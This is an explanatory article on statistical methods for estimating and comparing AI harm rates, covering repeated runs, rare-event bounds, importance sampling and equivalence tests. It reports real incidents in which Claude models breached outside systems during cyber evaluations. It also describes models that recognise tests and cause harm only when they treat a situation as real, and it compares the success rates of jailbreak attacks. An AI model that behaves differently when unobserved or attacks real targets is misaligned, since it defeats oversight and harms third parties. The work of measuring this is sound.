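A simpler method, the plug-in formula, substitutes the observed rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$. Here it gives $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. This is equivalent to drawing five runs with replacement, so the same safe run can count several times.

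The plug-in answer is right here if the true harm rate is exactly 10%, but the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and repeated tests would find different numbers of harmful runs. Over many ten-run tests of a task with a 10% harm rate, the plug-in estimate averages 35%, while the true any-of-5 rate is 41%. Chen and colleagues found that the formula still underestimates the any-of-k rate even when $m$ is more than five times $k$. This bias makes a system look safer than it is, especially when there are few runs.

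On a single task, the plug-in estimate can still be more accurate than the unbiased one. In this example its typical error is 29 points, compared with 33 for the unbiased estimate, because it varies less. Averaged over 100 such tasks, the unbiased estimate's error shrinks to 3.3 points, but the plug-in estimate is still about 6 points too low. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that a smaller standard error doesn't by itself make an estimator more accurate, because the standard error leaves out bias.

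The matching estimate for the all-of-k rate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$, the share of k-run groups in which every run contains the event. The plug-in formula, $(c/m)^k$, overestimates this rate on average.

The evaluator should apply either estimator to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the overall average instead would give an any-of-10 rate of 65% for every row of the 10% table. Both estimators need at least $k$ runs per task.

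The runs must be independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the practice of counting the test cases for one program as if they were separate attempts. Attackers who learn from each failure don't make independent attempts either, so an any-of-k rate from simple repeats could greatly understate their success. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) ran 50 harmful requests three times each and reported both the average rate of harmful compliance and the any-of-3 rate. It also tried an adaptive attack called PAIR and checked the three best attempts for each request, but reported those results separately because the three attempts came from the same search.

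### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

An experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows how much the three rates can differ for a single agent. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

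Most published scores come from a single pass through the benchmark. Over ten passes, the gap between the best and worst score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine passes per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks.

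The table compares two of the agents with what would happen if every task had the same success rate:

| Success rate | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 with nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Any-of-5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Any-of-5 if all tasks were equal | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| All-of-5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| All-of-5 if all tasks were equal | 0.5% | 10.3% |

DeepSWE-preview would solve about half of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only about a sixth of them all five times. Both agents were far more consistent on individual tasks than they would be if every task had the same success rate. The variation between passes supports this, since DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with the 2.1 expected if every task had a success rate of 34.4%. This corresponds to an ICC of about 0.5, although ten passes give only a rough estimate.

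Temperature affected the models differently. With the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference well within the noise. Runs diverged later at temperature 0, but the variation between passes did not fall for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56.

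The best temperature can also depend on $k$. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, so a large set is more likely to include a correct one. Similarly, the setting with the lowest average harm rate may not have the lowest any-of-100 harm rate.

### Reporting the rate on each task

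Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting all three rates together, with enough detail about individual tasks to show where a system has become worse. They compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the average would not know to check.

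Across all five business areas in the same study, the any-of-5 rate showed no statistically significant improvement, and the any-of-20 rates were almost identical. Training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. A safety measure could similarly lower the average harm rate while leaving an attacker who can try 20 times almost as likely to succeed.

A simple table can show much of this. *Bank-World* (2026) ran two models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks and counted how many tasks each model completed never, sometimes or always:

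| Model | No successes | One to seven | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 tasks | 19 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Opus | 8 tasks | 11 tasks | 6 tasks |

Gemini completed more tasks at least once, but only Opus completed any task every time. For harmful behaviour, the same three columns would separate tasks with no observed harm, intermittent harm and harm on every run. Developers can easily reproduce harm that occurs on every run, but they need many runs to test a fix for intermittent harm.

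When there are only a few scenarios, an evaluator can list the rate for each. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) does this for ten scenarios in which an agent could authorise a harmful act, with 240 responses to each. One version of the agent authorised the act in 78.2% of all responses, but its rate ranged from 55.0% in a scenario about consumer data to 95.8% in one about a drug launch. With several hundred tasks, a histogram is more practical, but the evaluator should also publish $c$ and $m$ for each task. Other researchers can then calculate the any-of-k and all-of-k rates for any $k$ up to $m$.

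Like estimates of the ICC, such a histogram exaggerates the differences between tasks when there are few runs per task. If every task had a true harm rate of 10% and was run ten times, about 35% of tasks would still show no harm, and about 26% would show an observed rate of 20% or more.

The reported rates also need confidence intervals. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) calculates them for average success rates by repeatedly resampling the tasks with replacement and keeping all 20 results for each task drawn. The same method works for any-of-k rates when the claim extends to tasks similar to those tested.

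### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to reporting these rates is that estimating them takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the models they hosted themselves, and they acknowledge that the cost is a problem for academic groups. They reply that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long term. This is plausible for a decision to release an agent, but less so for a small change that developers can easily reverse.

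*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs. It uses the results of five or ten runs per task to fit a mixture of beta distributions to the tasks' success rates. The fitted distribution gives the any-of-$k$ and all-of-$k$ rates for any $k$, including values larger than the number of runs.

Tironi and colleagues tested the plug-in formula and the fitted distribution on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks that had 80 recorded runs per task. With ten runs per task, the plug-in formula's estimate of the all-of-60 rate was off by 12.0 points on average, and the fitted distribution's was off by 4.9. The plug-in formula needed about 30 runs per task to be as accurate as the fitted distribution was with ten. With at least $k$ runs per task, the unbiased estimator was more accurate than the fitted distribution, so they recommend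 it in that case.

Their data are correct answers to mathematics and science questions, and extrapolation is riskier for rare harm. A task with a 1% harm rate has a 95% chance of showing no harm in five runs, so five runs usually can't distinguish it from a task that never leads to harm. Yet the any-of-60 rate is 45% for the first task and zero for the second. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) combines a beta distribution with a separate group of tasks whose success rate is exactly zero. For harm rates, five runs per task may not show whether such a group exists, so the estimated any-of-60 rate could depend mostly on whether the analyst includes one.

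## What can a test say about behaviour too rare to appear in it?

Five clean runs of a task can't distinguish a harm rate of 1% from a rate of zero. More runs help, but a clean test of any size leaves some harm rates that it can't rule out. If the harm rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

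$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of n independent runs produces no harmful behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful run in more than 95% of such tests. The rule requires a separate random draw for each run, since 300 clean copies that all share one draw rule out very little.

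A harm rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful runs in a million uses. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs, three times the number of uses. Even at a rate of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful run in a million uses. Cutting that chance to 5% requires a rate of about one in 20 million, and showing that the rate is that low takes nearly 60 million clean runs.

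### Which harm rates can a clean result separate?

An evaluator may also want to know whether a clean result favours one harm rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For $n$ clean runs it is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^n$$

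A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls to 7%.

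Kaur calculates how many clean runs it takes to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a given factor:

| Reduction in the odds | 1% or 0.5% | 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.001% or 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the safe and unsafe rates start out equally likely, those odds must fall by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice.

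Every budget therefore has a boundary. Let $N$ be the largest number of runs the testers can afford, $k$ the reduction they need and $r$ the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. No clean result can meet the standard if the higher rate is below about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln k}{N(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 runs, $r = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, the boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has only 2,100 items. For harms rarer than this boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

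The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is elementary and easy to check. Kaur states that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This compares two reassuring results, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate.

The upper bound on the behaviour's rate assumes roughly independent trials. It is higher when trials are clustered, for example when prompts share a template. If an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each on the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

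A good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts with no unsafe behaviour, if the unsafe model's rate of such behaviour is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds 85% of the time against a safe model, the ratio is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, and a failed campaign is much weaker evidence of safety. To measure the 90% success rate, testers need a reference model that they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them.

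### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A clean answer counts as zero in these calculations, whether the model was close to a harmful answer or nowhere near one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps:

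1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

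The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a form called the Gumbel distribution, in which this relationship is approximately linear. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 2:

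| Queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harm here. But the most dangerous of 100,000 queries, if asked repeatedly, would get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

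Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

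They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single answer. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword. In three of four cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

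The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break the first assumption. The ten scores also depend on which queries are in the sample. In the experiments, deployment was at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, so they did not test forecasts across a gap as large as 1,000 queries to a billion.

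### Importance sampling

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling is expensive. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way, in which testers sample from an altered model that causes harm more often and then correct for the alteration. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces output $y$, let $q(y)$ be the same probability for the altered model, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $N$ outputs from the altered model, the estimated harm rate is

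$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the disk agent can destroy the named file by deleting or overwriting it, and does each in 0.05% of runs, so the harm rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate.

The testers now build an altered agent that deletes the file in 10% of runs and overwrites it in another 10%. Each harmful run gets a weight of 0.0005/0.10 = 0.005. In 1,000 runs, about 200 are harmful, and the estimate is 200 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.1%. The standard error is 0.006 percentage points, which ordinary sampling would need about 250,000 runs to match.

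This example has only two harmful outputs, so the testers could have read their probabilities directly from the original model. Real harms can happen in far too many ways to list, but testers can compute $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ for each output they sample by multiplying its token probabilities under each model.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built altered models for importance sampling by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. Across five openly available models and 313 harmful requests, importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, at harm rates down to about one in 10,000.

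The brute-force results were themselves uncertain at such low rates. They used 10,000 answers per request, and a model that gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 has a 37% chance of giving none in that many. Grader errors could also inflate the results. With 10,000 samples per request, the grader flagged at least one Llama 3.1 8B answer as harmful for 74% of requests, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. If the grader wrongly flagged an average of one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Comparing two sampling methods that use the same grader wouldn't reveal these errors.

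Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

### When the variance explodes

Importance sampling can be much worse than ordinary sampling if the altered model neglects one of the ways to cause harm. Suppose a second altered agent deletes the file in 20% of runs but overwrites it in only one run in 100,000:

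| | Original agent | First altered agent | Second altered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file | 0.05% | 10% | 20% |
| Overwrites the file | 0.05% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Weight of a deletion | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Weight of an overwrite | 1 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Standard error, 1,000 runs | 0.1 points | 0.006 points | 0.5 points |

The second altered agent causes harm as often as the first, but the estimate based on it has a standard error 80 times as large. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, the agent never overwrites the file. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true rate, yet it looks precise because the standard error calculated from the observed weights is only 0.003 points. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single overwrite adds 5 points to the estimate. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates.

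Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two causes of variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true harm rate and $r$ is the altered model's harm rate. The term $\chi^2$ is zero if the altered model makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor, and grows as those factors diverge. The part in brackets is 4 for the first altered agent, about 25,000 for the second, and 999 for ordinary sampling.

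Yang and colleagues train the altered model's weights to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, using two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For some of the rarest events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. Those events were appearances of a particular token, chosen because a separate calculation could confirm their probabilities. The results therefore support the method's accuracy on simple events, but don't show that it can find every route to a complex harm.

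Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than the altered one. They start many answers, pause partway and generate more continuations of those that look risky. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look risky. The method could continue 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. Each risky copy then counts for 0.02/50 = 0.04% of the total, and each of the others for 0.98/50 = 1.96%. If ten risky copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated harm rate is 0.4%.

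The estimate is unbiased no matter how the testers decide which answers look risky, but poor choices make it noisy. A single harmful ending among the answers that looked safe would add almost 2 points to the estimate. To use this method on an agent, testers would also have to copy the state of its disk and tools at each pause.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into levels and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each level to the next. For example, six levels with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses levels, to estimate how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to severe responses, and needs only ordinary API access to the model. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were possible, but the paper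 makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

### Reusing records of real use

Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, so that the test queries resemble those in deployment. Queries in existing benchmarks often don't. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary chats, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

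Replaying past usage works well for single questions but less well for longer conversations, where the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer. If the new model answers differently, the user's recorded message no longer fits. Recorded tool results have the same problem.

Off-policy evaluation, a method from reinforcement learning, deals with this by reweighting complete recorded runs. It uses the importance-sampling formula, with $q$ as the policy that produced the records and $p$ as the new policy. The weights depend only on the probabilities of the agent's actions, because the probabilities of the user's replies and the tool results cancel as long as the environment would respond to the same actions in the same way.

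The old policy must have had some chance of taking every harmful course of action the new one could take. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p can all break this condition, and reweighting cannot account for courses of action the old policy could never take. The developer must also have logged the old policy's action probabilities or be able to recompute them.

Long runs are a problem even when the two policies are similar, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the new policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 50% and 50% at each step, while the old one used 60% and 40%. The average squared weight grows by a factor of $0.5^2/0.6 + 0.5^2/0.4 = 1.042$ per step. Dividing the number of runs by this average gives a common measure of how many runs the records are effectively worth:

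| Steps per run | Average squared weight | Effective number of runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 665 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 130 |
| 100 | 59 | 17 |
| 200 | 3,500 | Less than 1 |

Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for small changes that affect only a few decisions in each run. Angell and colleagues limit the same problem by using their altered model for only the first part of an answer and the original model for the rest, so every ratio after the switch is 1.

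### Three breaches in 141,006 runs

Records can also reveal rare harm directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models might have reached the internet. The models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The review found three incidents in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems.

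Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.2. But one incident consisted of four runs against the same organisation, so six runs involved a breach. Counting runs instead of incidents gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.6 to 9.3. This second interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the four related runs were independent.

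Neither rate is a good estimate of how often Claude would attack a real system. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A breach of this kind was impossible in correctly sealed runs, so adding them to the total lowers the rate without providing evidence about the model. For example, eight misconfigured runs with a breach rate of 80% would produce about six breaches, no matter how many sealed runs the evaluator added.

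A figure of 80% is realistic for at least one model. Anthropic later simulated one of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public package registry. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The original incidents involved three different models, so a pooled rate does not give the rate for any one of them. All three models ran without the misuse classifiers that protect Anthropic's public products, which limits what the incidents show about ordinary use.

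The first count was also incomplete, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which recorded a breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic disclosed the breach on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

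The apparent rate fell from one in 23,500 (six in 141,006) to one in 69 million (seven in 481 million), a factor of almost 3,000, even though the number of known breaches had risen. To get a useful rate, an evaluator would have to count only the runs with an open connection, separately for each model and type of task. Anthropic has not published those totals.

One of the incidents also shows why it is risky to judge a model from a single run. The July review reported that an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

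### When a model detects the test

All of these methods estimate a harm rate under test conditions. Suppose an agent causes harm in 5% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests, and it recognises 999 of every 1,000 test runs as tests. Its harm rate in testing is 0.005%. A test with 3,000 runs would have an 86% chance of showing no harm, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound is correct for test conditions, but customers would face a harm rate of 5%, which is 50 times the bound. Three million test runs would estimate the 0.005% rate precisely, but the estimate would be no closer to 5%.

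Combining different tests doesn't solve the problem either. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers it is in a test, all the results depend on that strategy, and together they can't provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. Reference models can also mislead testers, because a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a reference model that doesn't hide its behaviour may succeed much less often against a model that does.

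Mistaking real use for a test can also increase harm. In the package-registry incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic at first took such statements as a sign of what its models believed, but later withdrew that claim, partly because editing the transcript to make the environment look more real barely changed what Mythos 5 did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

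Edits like these let testers measure how much a model's harm rate depends on how real the environment seems, though only for the clues they think to change. In the simulated version of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their harm rate of about 30% may not carry over to a real network.

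## How can two stochastic policies be compared?

Two harm rates, such as those of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulated incident, support a comparison only if they estimate the same quantity. Doctors would not compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, for example, however many patients they had. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to fulfil. The two quantities being estimated must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each reported rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

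Published comparisons of attacks have made a similar mistake. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack on the same model. Its attack collected 392 answers to each prompt, eight at each of 49 decoder settings, and counted as a success if the answer that looked most harmful was harmful. The rival attack got one answer per prompt. If a single answer to a prompt is harmful 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which attack is more effective.

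### Attempts, decoder settings and graders

To separate the effect of decoder settings from that of extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of the study's 100 prompts at every setting. With Llama 2 13B Chat, the average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 climbed as the settings became more random. Higher temperatures made harmful answers less likely for many prompts, but raised the rate for others from practically zero to a small positive value, which 49 attempts are often enough to reveal. The settings had some effect on the single-answer rate of the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, which rose more clearly with temperature.

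Simply repeating a prompt can rival elaborate attacks. In 50 attempts per prompt at temperature 2, with no attack, Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of another set of 160 prompts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, and many were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

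Graders can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let $\alpha$ be the true harm rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the grader flags and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. With $t$ = 76% and $f$ = 16% on the first model, the reported rate is 46%. With $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 30% on the second, it is 60%. An evaluator who knows $t$ and $f$ for each model can correct the error by subtracting $f$ from the reported rate and dividing by $t - f$, which gives 50% for both. Estimating $t$ and $f$ requires people to check a sample of answers from every model, and Chouldechova and colleagues write that attack studies rarely report such checks.

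In one cited study, an attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based grader. When a language model graded the same attack, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' order.

The format of the test can matter as much as the grader. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same test items as multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and the measured rates differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show that the models became more or less safe. But testing two policies in different formats could by itself produce a gap of this size.

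### Pairing by task and by seed

Once two rates have the same estimand, the next step is to estimate their difference as precisely as possible. If both policies attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one policy's rate from the other's on each task and average the results. The variance of this paired difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{p}_A, \hat{p}_B)$$

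The covariance is positive if the policies tend to find the same tasks dangerous. Take two policies that each have a harm rate of about 20%, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, and ten runs on each of 100 tasks:

| Correlation between the policies' harm rates across tasks | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0, or separate tasks for each policy | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.1 points |
| 0.8 | 2.2 points |
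| 1 | 1.3 points |

An observed difference of 5 points would be well within the noise in the first row but statistically significant in the third. This improvement requires no extra runs. Miller recommends reporting the correlation along with the difference and its standard error, so readers can see how much the pairing helped.

Pairing works especially well when combined with repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* considers two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval. Without pairing and with one answer per problem, their scores would have to differ by at least about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this minimum to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

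Testers can also pair the randomness in the environment by giving both policies the same environment seeds, so that the same web pages load slowly and the same commands time out. Suppose time-outs occur in 20% of runs. After a time-out, policy A causes harm half the time and policy B a quarter of the time, and neither causes harm otherwise. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points if the time-outs are independent and 3.1 if they are shared.

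When two policies are run with the same environment seed, every later event can still differ between the runs if the environment takes its random numbers from a single sequence and one policy makes an extra tool call. Giving each event its own seed avoids this. The test also needs many environment seeds, since a single one would limit the claim to one fixed version of the environment. Sharing the seed for token sampling is less useful, because two different models soon produce different contexts.

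If the tasks come in related groups, the differences may be related too. Miller's clustered standard error also works for paired differences, using the difference on each task instead of a single policy's score. Suppose 100 tasks come from ten templates, and policy A's harm rate is 50 points higher than policy B's on the ten tasks from one template and the same on the other 90. The average difference is 5 points. Treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so A looks clearly worse. Clustering by template gives 4.7 points, because the whole difference comes from one template. A is worse on tasks from that template, but the test can't show whether it would be worse on average across new templates.

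### Showing that two policies are equally safe

A difference that isn't significant does not show that two policies are equally safe. If each policy causes harm in 10 of 100 independent runs, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval extends from −7 to 7 percentage points. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test can't detect anything, so treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward developers for testing as little as possible.

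An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two policies are similar. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. If the only worry is that a new policy is more harmful than the old one, only the upper end of the interval for the increase in harm has to be below the margin.

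Suppose both policies have a true harm rate of 10%. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs this many independent runs per policy:

| Margin | Equivalent in both directions | New policy not worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 | 450 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 15,400 | 11,100 |

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, and set a margin of 2 points in advance for differences too small to matter. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, a statistically significant effect but within the margin. The third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate model calls, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

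Averages over several models can also hide opposite changes. On questions that test whether models flatter the user, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An equivalence result for the average would not have applied to either model.

The margin largely determines what the result means. A margin of two percentage points may be sensible if the old policy's harm rate is 30%, but if that rate is 1%, a new policy could cause harm almost three times as often and still pass. Evaluators also have to choose the margin before they see the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the prediction errors of language models with different internal designs. Five of ten pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its error scale, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

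### Rule-breaking in 475 cyber tests per model

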